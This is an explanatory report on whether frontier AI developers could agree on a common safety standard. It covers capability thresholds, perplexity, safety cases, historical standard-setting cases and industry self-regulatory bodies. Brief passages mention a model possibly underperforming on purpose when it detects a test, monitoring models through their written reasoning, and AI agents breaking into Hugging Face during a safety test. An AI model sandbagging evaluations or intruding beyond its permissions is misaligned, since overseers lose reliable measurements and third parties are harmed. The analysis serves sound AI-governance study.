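The same formula gives no usable result for biological weapons. Researchers can correct estimates of cyber harm as they learn about real attacks, but successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties are all hypothetical.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply together the chances of succeeding at each stage. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly, a 2% chance of making the weapon and a 10% chance of delivering it, so the overall chance is one in 1,000. Perfect advice on planning could at most double that chance, but help that raised the chance of making the weapon from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten.

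The available tests mostly cover knowledge, where models are already strong. On one virology test, the best models scored about 52% and human experts about 22%. It is much harder to test whether a model helps someone do the physical work. Anthropic's trials come closest, by comparing how well people do with and without the model. People did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

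Anterola and colleagues argue that the leading companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons already mean much the same thing. If so, the thresholds lack a measurement, which better drafting will not supply. They say this measurement would require experts to estimate, with a range of uncertainty, how much AI helps at each of the difficult physical stages, and a simulation to combine the estimates. The result would still be expert opinion, since there are no attacks to check it against, but companies could at least use the same experts and the same questions.

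### The speed of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of estimating harm. A model would cross their threshold if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months. They chose this condition to fit the wording of all three leading companies' thresholds.

Anthropic's test is whether progress has doubled. Double speed for a year gives 24 months' progress, a gain of 12 months. The common test's five times the normal speed for three months gives 15 months' progress, which is the same gain. But a company that stayed at double speed for several years would meet Anthropic's test and never meet the common one. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for Anthropic, which is almost at the company's own threshold and far below five. A floor at the common test's level would therefore add nothing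 for Anthropic, which has the most detailed policy on the subject.

A fivefold increase in the pace of AI progress would at least be easy to detect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, with an uncertainty range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 twelve weeks later. At five times that pace, the score would have risen by about 17 points instead of 3.5, a difference too large to mistake for noise. At double the pace, it would have risen by 7 points, which is much harder to distinguish from 3.5 when each score is uncertain by about 2 points.

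The test needs benchmarks that last long enough to show a trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations, whose reliability is increasingly in doubt. Benchmark scores alone also can't show an auditor why progress sped up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's own measure of training progress improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

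### Perplexity

OpenAI used perplexity as its measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set common limits.

A language model predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. To measure perplexity, testers show the model text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. Suppose it gave 50% to one token and 12.5% to the next. The geometric mean is 25%, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, or 0 on the logarithmic scale that OpenAI reports.

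OpenAI measured its models on internal company code, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The table gives the published values. The middle column converts them to ordinary perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
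| Below 0.80 | Under 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. If he is right, perplexity could give a warning where a benchmark could not, because people can only write benchmarks for abilities they have thought of. Developers can also measure perplexity on the base model, before the training that turns it into a product.

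Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence.

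The unknown minimum matters for anyone setting a series of thresholds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that many measures with a fixed maximum or minimum are closely related to measures without one, and that the two can support opposite policies. For example, a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point, but the number of tasks it attempts per error rises from 100 to 1,000. Similarly, equal changes in perplexity could correspond to very unequal changes in danger.

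The omission of reasoning is probably the most serious weakness. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better than either. A limit set between GPT-4.5's score and the other two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, a much more capable system. The graph may also fail to correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

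Companies' models also divide text differently, which makes their scores difficult to compare. Suppose two models predict a 400-byte passage equally well, each with a total log score of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its average score per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 80 longer tokens, its average is 1.00, which looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models a score of 0.20.

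Suleyman also provided the first direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI. But he called the access to OpenAI's data a special case, and a permanent standard would need someone else to hold the test text. If the text were public, developers could deliberately or accidentally train on it, which would improve their scores without making their models more intelligent.

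Other researchers were more positive about perplexity as one measure among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for many possible limits on AI development and urged other companies to publish their figures. A colleague at METR, writing personally as Tenobrus, was unsure whether it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. thezvi also wants Anthropic to publish its scores, but notes that US securities law may make this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation ends.

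In a short blog post, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) rejects perplexity as a trigger for safety rules. He would instead test, in an isolated environment, whether a model completes dangerous tasks or exceeds its permissions. His objection is fair if perplexity is used alone, since two models with the same score could behave very differently when given access to a company's computers. But OpenAI, which describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", would combine it with other evaluations.

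Pachocki's proposal would also let developers pass the first limit only if people could still monitor what their models were doing. Developers can often read a model's written reasoning at present, and Pachocki suggests that they might need, for example, a successor to this kind of monitoring. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Reuters found the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (PYMNTS) notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date either. Developers might therefore use perplexity to decide when to stop, but they would need a different measure to decide when it was safe to continue.

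### Safety cases

Companies could agree on how to present their reasoning, for example in a safety case, without agreeing on a measure of risk. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe in this particular use". The company divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One company might argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a biological weapon, and cite a trial with novices. Another might accept that its model has the knowledge but argue that its filters would stop an attacker, and cite the results of attempts to get past them.

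Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems it has good reason to trust. The first argument stops working as models improve, and the developer then has to depend on the others.

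A safety case addresses a weakness that Ziosi and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks, which often do not explain how a test result translates into risk. The author of a safety case has to write that step down, and a reviewer can challenge it. An expected-harm calculation or a perplexity score could be part of the evidence. But comparing two good safety cases would not show which model is more dangerous, and a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

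The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to prove that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has argued that this encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

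Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that authors would think about what could go wrong. Leveson would have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. An AI company could do this by giving a second team the same evidence and asking it to argue against release. The team's members would need access to unpublished test results, and their pay and careers could not depend on the model being released on time.

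## What has made rivals adopt one standard

AI companies may not have to wait for a good measure of risk before they agree on a standard. American and European aircraft makers follow the same software standard, DO-178C, although nobody knows how much it reduces the chance of a failure. Car makers and payment card companies have also replaced their separate standards with common ones. Other rivals have tried to agree on a common standard and failed, in one case after more than a decade.

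| Attempt | Parties | What forced the issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified screw thread, 1948 | Britain, Canada and the United States | Parts that did not fit in two world wars | Success: matching national standards |
| ISO/TS 16949 on quality in car supply, 1999 | Eight car makers and five trade associations | Suppliers facing several sets of audits | Success: one standard in place of four |
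| PCI DSS on payment card security, 2004 | Five card companies | Fraud, and shops facing several programmes | Success: one standard |
| DO-178C and ED-12C on aircraft software, 2011 | RTCA and EUROCAE | Aircraft that need approval in America and Europe | Success: one text under two numbers |
| Common Criteria on computer security, 1996 | Six countries at first | Products that each country evaluated again | Partial: one text, but less recognition since 2014 |
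| ISO/IEC 17305 on machinery safety, cancelled in 2015 | An ISO committee and an IEC committee | Confusion between two standards | Failure: both standards remain |
| UN agreements on vehicles, 1958 and 1998 | Dozens of governments | Cars that makers had to redesign for each market | Failure: two approval systems remain |
| Convergence of accounting rules, from 2002 | The American and international accounting boards | Accounting scandals and a change in EU law | Failure: some matching rules, but two systems |

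The screw-thread standard mainly makes parts fit together, so, like a railway gauge, it needs little enforcement. The other standards impose costs that a company might prefer to avoid, so they are more like a safety standard for AI.

### War and the screw thread

British bolts often did not fit American nuts, because British threads had an angle of 55 degrees and American ones 60. This caused problems for Canada in both world wars, since its factories built equipment to British designs but got many of their parts from the United States. At the 1948 signing of the agreement on a unified thread, Canada's trade minister, C. D. Howe, recalled that manufacturers had had to redesign equipment around the parts they could get. The National Bureau of Standards' *Unified Screw Thread Standards* contains the speeches, the agreement and the dimensions of the thread.

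An American delegation had gone to France and England in 1919 to look for a common screw thread, but the visit and further talks in the 1920s failed to produce one. The three countries tried again during the Second World War, with conferences in New York in 1943, London in 1944 and Ottawa in 1945. William Batt, who chaired the council behind the project, said they had almost agreed by then. He suspected that if the war had gone on slightly longer, they would have reached an agreement within months. The pressure eased after the war, and the talks took three more years.

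The war therefore explains why the talks restarted better than why they succeeded. Government purchasing probably contributed more to their success. Howe hoped to specify the new thread for all Canadian defence equipment, and the British expected the armed services of all three countries to use it in new designs wherever they could. Manufacturers that wanted military orders would have to learn to make it.

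Britain had to change the most, since it gave up its own thread angle for the American one. The negotiators made the standard easier to adopt. They allowed the tip of a bolt's thread to be either flat or rounded, and they left out sizes below a quarter of an inch, where Britain had a separate system that was hard to change. The United States kept an older class of thread for aircraft until it could check whether the new one was a satisfactory substitute.

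The countries also declared that parts made to any of their national standards would be interchangeable, so each standards body could keep publishing its own rather than adopt a single document. Britain issued the basic dimensions in 1949 and standards for particular nuts and bolts in 1951, according to Commercial Motor's *Unified Screw Thread Adopted*. The British had warned that the full change would take a considerable time. They never completed it, because British industry began to move to metric sizes in 1965.

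### Customers that set the terms

In 1994, the three big American car makers published QS-9000, a common quality standard for their suppliers. According to LIMSWiki's *ISO/TS 16949*, the car makers' representatives learned at a meeting in Europe the next year that Germany, Italy and France had similar standards. A supplier that sold to car makers in all these countries could face a separate audit for each. In 1996, American and European car makers set up the International Automotive Task Force (IATF) to write one shared standard.

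The result, ISO/TS 16949, came out in March 1999, but publishing it did not make suppliers adopt it. Whitmore and Kalogeridis reported in the magazine Quality Digest that by 2002 certifiers had issued about 1,700 certificates to the new standard, compared with more than 22,000 to QS-9000. Both worked for the American trade association that had helped write the new standard, so they had no reason to understate its progress.

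That July, DaimlerChrysler told its parts suppliers that they must have the new certificate by 1 July 2004. In August, it joined Ford and General Motors in announcing that QS-9000 would expire on 14 December 2006, so suppliers could no longer put off the change. BSI's *ISO/TS 16949 Automotive* reports over 47,500 certificates some time after the 2009 revision, and VDA QMC's *Statistics and data on the IATF* gives 93,713 certified sites for the successor standard, IATF 16949.

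The overlap between the two standards made the change easier. A General Motors representative said the new text already contained 90% of QS-9000, and both were based on ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Each car maker could also add its own requirements, which auditors had to treat as equally important. The task force made audits more uniform by setting common qualifications for auditors and using five regional offices to supervise certifiers. This made it harder for suppliers to seek out a lenient certifier.

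The standard still does not unite the whole industry. The list of member car makers in IATF France's *IATF Global* includes Geely of China but no Japanese or Korean company. The founders worked together as an ad hoc group for three decades before they registered an association in Brussels, which IATF (2026) announced in March.

By the early 2000s, the payment card companies Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a programme to make shops protect customers' card details. A shop that accepted all five cards had to follow overlapping rules while online fraud was growing. In December 2004, the companies aligned their programmes in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. In 2006, the five companies set up a council to maintain the standard.

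A shop cannot easily refuse the standard, because its bank makes compliance a condition of accepting cards. Each card company still decides how to enforce the standard and which shops need a full audit, so the companies could agree on the text without agreeing on penalties.

PCI DSS also shows that adopting one standard does not guarantee safety. The American retailer Target obtained a certificate of compliance in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its systems.

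### A joint text before the rules could diverge

In aviation, RTCA and EUROCAE had published the same software standard since the early 1980s, so there were never two established standards to merge. The main risk was that the two bodies would diverge at the next revision. They set up a joint committee, which worked from 2005 to 2011 on DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The American and European authorities recognised it in 2013.

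Both sides had good reasons to keep a single standard. Boeing and Airbus sell to airlines worldwide, and the same suppliers make electronics for both. A second standard would have required those suppliers to produce extra evidence for unchanged software. The authorities on both sides also treat the document as a de facto standard.

The committee kept most of the previous edition. It covered newer techniques, such as formal methods and object-oriented programming, in separate supplements that apply only when a developer uses those techniques. Disagreements over a technique therefore did not have to hold up the main text. Even with these advantages, the revision took more than six years.

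The United States, Canada and four European countries had three sets of rules between them for evaluating the security of computer products. In 1996, they combined these into the first version of the Common Criteria. In 1998, five countries agreed to accept one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. By 2014, the agreement had 26 member countries.

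Under the common text, developers could write the list of security claims that evaluators would check, so two firewalls could have certificates at the same level after passing different tests. Laboratories in different countries also interpreted the criteria differently, and the American authorities lost confidence in the higher levels.

In 2014, the members narrowed the arrangement. They now have to recognise a certificate above the second level only if the evaluators used a detailed profile for that type of product, written jointly by several countries. A group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves. The Common Criteria gave members a shared vocabulary and method, but recognition also required shared tests. The AI companies' frameworks have a similar weakness, since each company sets its own thresholds.

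### Three attempts that stopped short

By 2012, a joint committee was working on a single standard to replace ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, according to *Working towards a merger of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061* (2012). A merger seemed promising because the two standards apply to the same machines and their grades partly match. Engineers were also confused about when they could use a component certified to one standard in a system designed to the other.

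The new standard, ISO/IEC 17305, was due to take effect in 2017. The ISO committee cancelled the project after its October 2015 meeting. Derek Jones explained in *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years* that the committee could not reconcile the differences by the deadline. Jones led the group responsible for IEC 62061 and worked for Rockwell Automation, which sells safety equipment to factories. He knew the project well, though he may have preferred to blame the deadline rather than the participants.

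The failed attempt to merge ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 faced real differences between the two standards. ISO 13849 covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems as well as electrical ones and suits simpler machines, while IEC 62061 deals with electrical and programmable systems and more complex safety functions. Manufacturers could also manage without a merged standard, since European regulators accept either one. Some machine makers, especially outside Europe, had questioned whether they needed a merger.

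While the merger was under way, ISO revised ISO 13849-1 separately. The revised text then became a harmonised standard under the EU's machinery law (Collier, 2016, *Update to BS EN ISO 13849-1, third edition 2015*). Manufacturers could therefore keep using a familiar standard with full legal effect.

Jones (2016), in *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled*, expected both committees to draw on the work on the cancelled standard and keep their own standards converging. Later guidance, described in DIN's *Safety of machinery*, helps engineers apply either standard but replaces neither.

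For cars, the main obstacle to a single standard is how governments check compliance. Under the UN agreement of 1958, a government authority approves each type of vehicle or part before sale, and other members that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The United States has never joined the agreement. There, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the safety agency then buys some to test and can order a recall.

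The 1998 agreement was meant to avoid this problem. Its members, which include the United States, the EU, Japan and China, write technical requirements that contain no approval procedure. A government that votes for a requirement must start its own process for adopting it, but may decide not to adopt it. The United States adopted the first one, on door locks, within three years. In 2008 it voted for a requirement to make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians, but its safety agency did not propose a matching rule until 2024.

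In August 2025, as part of a trade deal, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. That could spare manufacturers a second approval, but the two sides would still have separate standards.

The accounting boards started with stronger political support. Confidence in American rules fell after Enron collapsed in December 2001 and WorldCom in July 2002, both following accounting fraud. The EU had just decided that its listed companies must use international rules from 2005. In September 2002, the American and international boards promised to make their standards compatible.

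They had some success, above all a nearly identical standard on revenue in 2014. But their 2016 standards on leases differ, as do their rules on losses from bad loans. The American market regulator considered moving domestic companies to the international rules, but its staff did not recommend the move in their final report in 2012.

Switching to the international accounting rules would have been expensive for some companies. American rules let a company assume that it sells its newest stock first, which lowers its reported profit when prices are rising. The international rules forbid this method. American tax law lets a company use it for tax only if the company also uses it in its accounts, so a company that switched could have faced a larger tax bill.

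Mutual recognition can make different standards tolerable, which leaves less reason to unify them. Since 2007, the regulator has let foreign companies file accounts under the international rules without converting the figures to American ones. This saved the companies money immediately, but it probably made a single system less urgent. European acceptance of both machinery standards may have had the same effect on the proposed merger.

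### How committees reach agreement

*Coordination through Committees and Markets*, by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1988), compares two ways for rivals to settle on a common technical standard. They can negotiate in a committee before any of them makes an irrevocable choice, or one can commit publicly and hope the others follow. In the paper, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it gives better results overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

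A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two companies have the same scores as the rival powers that each preferred their own AI tests. If both use one company's standard, that company scores 3 and the other scores 2. If they use different standards, each scores 0. In each round, each company has a 50% chance of insisting on its own standard.

| In one round | Chance | If companies act alone | If companies meet in a committee |
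|---|---|---|---|
| One holds firm and the other does not | 50% | Common standard | Common standard |
| Both hold firm | 25% | Permanent split | They meet again |
| Neither holds firm | 25% | They wait another round | They meet again |

Acting alone in the market, the companies take 1.3 rounds and score 1.67 each on average, but a third of the time they end up permanently split. In a committee with no deadline, a clash only delays agreement, so they always agree eventually. They take two rounds on average and score 2.5 each, before subtracting any loss from delay.

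A deadline reduces the committee's advantage. If it can meet only three times, it has a one in eight chance of disbanding without a standard. The machinery committee failed in roughly this way, although its members differed so much that more meetings might not have produced agreement.

Farrell and Saloner also considered a mixture in which companies negotiate but any of them may go ahead alone. This works better than a committee alone. Something similar happened with ISO/TS 16949, where a committee agreed on the text and DaimlerChrysler then sped up adoption by requiring it.

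Timothy Simcoe measured how commercial interests slow committees down by studying the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards computers use to exchange data over the internet. Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers, but as the internet grew, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, both submitted proposals on instant messaging while competing for that market.

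The figures here are from Simcoe (2010), *Standard Setting Committees*, the manuscript of an article published in 2012. He collected 2,601 draft documents from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he calculated the private-sector share of the email domains on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He compared this ratio with the time from a document's first draft to its last.

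Groups with more companies might also have harder technical problems, which could cause delay without any conflict. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the task force's other publications, which give information or describe experiments. These go through the same process, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Any extra delay that affected only the standards was probably due to conflict.

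Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to produce a standard. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which therefore added about 234 days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days. His other models give between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, which would mean a delay of roughly four to 12 months. The 12.3-day figure comes from a method that allows for authors who gave up on a controversial standard and published it as information instead.

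Two further results support this explanation. The link between company participation and delay was strongest in the areas closest to users' applications, where companies had the most new products at stake. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer than others, again relative to the informational documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors find it harder to make concessions that companies value, because they have no patents to license and no support to offer on another standard.

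The study covers one organisation and measures delay rather than failure. Internet standards need no separate enforcement once people use them, whereas a committee on AI safety would also have to argue about enforcement. Nearly every frontier developer is a company with a great deal at stake, so conflict on such a committee would probably be at least as strong. An eight-month delay would also be longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies' models.

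### Testing the conditions

The eight cases suggest seven conditions that might help rivals adopt one standard. The table grades each case on all seven. For demand, "yes" means that the main buyers or regulators insist on the same text. If each insists on a different text, the grade is "no".

| Case | Common demand | Few parties | Shared concepts | Narrow scope | Low switching cost | Recent shock | Room for additions |
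|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw thread (success) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car suppliers' quality (success) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Payment cards (success) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Aircraft software (success) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Common Criteria (partial) | Partly | At first | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
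| Machinery (failure) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Vehicles (failure) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Accounting (failure) | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Common demand best distinguishes the successes from the failures. It was at least partly present in every success and absent from every failure. Strict enforcement leads to one standard only when the regulators want the same one. American and European car regulators both enforce their own rules firmly, which gives manufacturers strong reasons to keep meeting two sets.

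Shared concepts also seem to distinguish the successful cases from the failures, but the ratings for this factor are less reliable because it is easy to see what two standards had in common after someone has merged them. If the machinery project had succeeded, the overlap between the two standards' grades might well have been rated "yes".

A low switching cost probably helps, since only one of the successful cases lacked it. The exception was the common screw thread, which Britain accepted even though it had to change more than its partners. The British government was a major buyer and could introduce the thread gradually, starting with new military equipment.

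Having few parties is not enough to produce a single standard. Two committees could not merge the machinery standards, and two boards could not unite the accounting rules. Small numbers may still be necessary, since all the successes had them and the Common Criteria ran into trouble after its membership grew. Room for local additions may also be necessary but is not sufficient. Every success allowed them, but so did the efforts to unify vehicle and accounting rules, which failed.

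Narrow scope and a recent shock are the weakest explanations for why rivals adopt one standard. ISO/TS 16949 succeeded even though it covers a supplier's whole quality management system, while the narrower machinery standard failed. The accounting boards began work during a scandal and still have two systems, whereas the car makers and the aviation committee agreed on standards without a disaster to prompt them.

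### The limits of eight cases

A condition can match the results by luck. Excluding the Common Criteria, there are seven cases, four of them successes. If an irrelevant condition held in four of the seven, the chance that those four would be exactly the successes is one in 35. With seven such independent conditions, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 18%.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. The ship classification societies agreed on common hull rules after two major oil spills, so adding this case would make shocks look more important. Failed attempts are harder to find than successes, because many end before anyone announces a project or gives it a number. The failures people remember may be unusually ambitious.

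Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Buyers cannot require a common standard until someone has written it, and DaimlerChrysler made ISO/TS 16949 compulsory only after the car makers had agreed on it. Common demand may therefore be partly a result of agreement. It probably also has some effect of its own, since few suppliers adopted the standard before their customers set a deadline.

### Rules for others and rules for oneself

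Most of the cost of the car makers' and card companies' standards fell on other businesses, an advantage that the table does not show. Ford and BMW were agreeing on what to require of their suppliers, and Visa and Mastercard on what to require of shops. Neither pair had to delay its own products or give a rival a chance to overtake it. AI companies that adopted a common safety standard would restrict themselves, so these two successes are weaker precedents than they first appear.

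Aviation is a closer match, since aircraft makers and their suppliers help write rules they have to follow. They accept those rules largely because authorities on both sides of the Atlantic can ground an aircraft. Aviation also had a common text early on, before each side had invested in its own.

Frontier AI already meets several of the conditions. There are few leading developers, their frameworks follow much the same procedure, and a company can rewrite its own framework in weeks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a shock to the whole industry. But buyers and regulators in the main markets do not yet demand the same standard. If the US and the EU enforced different standards, AI could end up like the car industry, with strict rules in both markets and companies that have learned to comply with both.

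Governments that buy frontier models could try what the three countries did with the screw thread, and write the same small set of tests into their contracts, starting with military and other sensitive uses. Developers could keep the rest of their frameworks. This would require less agreement than a full standard, but it would work only if the contracts were valuable enough for developers to accept the tests.

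## Whether an industry body can set and enforce a common standard

If governments do not demand a common safety standard for frontier AI, the developers could set up an organisation to write and enforce one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do so. Other American industries have long had such self-regulatory bodies, which their members fund. The nuclear operators' body has a good reputation, but the chemical industry's programme has a poor record on pollution. The stockbrokers' body has legal powers that the other two lack.

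### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. They also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety, because federal law makes all reactor owners share the cost of compensation after a large accident.

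INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work, interviews them and reviews records, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports from the public, but the utilities' chief executives see one another's grades at a yearly meeting, and Rees thought embarrassment in front of their peers influenced them strongly. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grade when it sets premiums, so a low grade can also cost a utility money.

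These pressures were not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. The case suggests that INPO's influence depends partly on a regulator that can close a plant.

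Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants during the 1980s, but INPO cannot be credited with the whole decline. The commission tightened its own rules in the same years, and no operators stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO and the commission also miss some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither organisation's inspectors had noticed.

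INPO also had the advantage that most of its members were local monopolies when they founded it, so a utility lost no customers by helping a neighbour run its reactor more safely. An AI company that shares a better way of testing models may help a direct competitor release a model sooner.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but they reported their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but apparently never did in the programme's first decade.

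Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 from a federal register in which factories must report toxic chemical releases, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. For each year, they calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and how far each plant was above or below that figure. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

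Suppose the average level for one kind of plant falls from 100 units to 80 in a year, while a member's plant falls from 100 to 90. The company can truthfully announce a 10% cut, even though its plant has gone from average to 12.5% worse than average.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Members also tended to pollute more for their size to begin with, so the programme may have attracted companies that wanted a better image. This makes the effect of joining harder to isolate, although tracking each plant over time partly solves the problem.

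Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, tried to correct for the kinds of companies that joined. The first found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants, but the second found that the programme had cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary AI standard would work better for protecting model weights, which developers already want to keep secure, than for preventing misuse that harms other people.

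### Where FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. It took its present form in 2007, when two older self-regulatory organisations merged their work.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets its power from Congress. A 1938 law let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. Congress later required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to such an association. FINRA is the only such association for ordinary brokers, so a firm that it expels generally has to leave the business. By contrast, a chemical company could leave Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme, and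 carry on making chemicals.

The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, it hears appeals from people FINRA has punished, and it can remove FINRA's officers for misconduct. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with similar powers would probably need similar supervision to survive a court challenge.

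FINRA can also police only the businesses within its jurisdiction. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA said was outside its authority. The SEC did have authority over that business, but it missed the fraud too. An AI body that tested models only before release would have a comparable gap, because models can cause harm while being tested, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

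### What AI companies have already set up

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has published guidance on what a frontier safety framework should contain, how to test for dangerous capabilities and how outside assessments might work. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum also set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research.

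This guidance has probably helped the companies use similar terms and methods. But the forum does not inspect or grade its members, and they can ignore its advice without penalty. In that respect it asks less of them than Responsible Care did.

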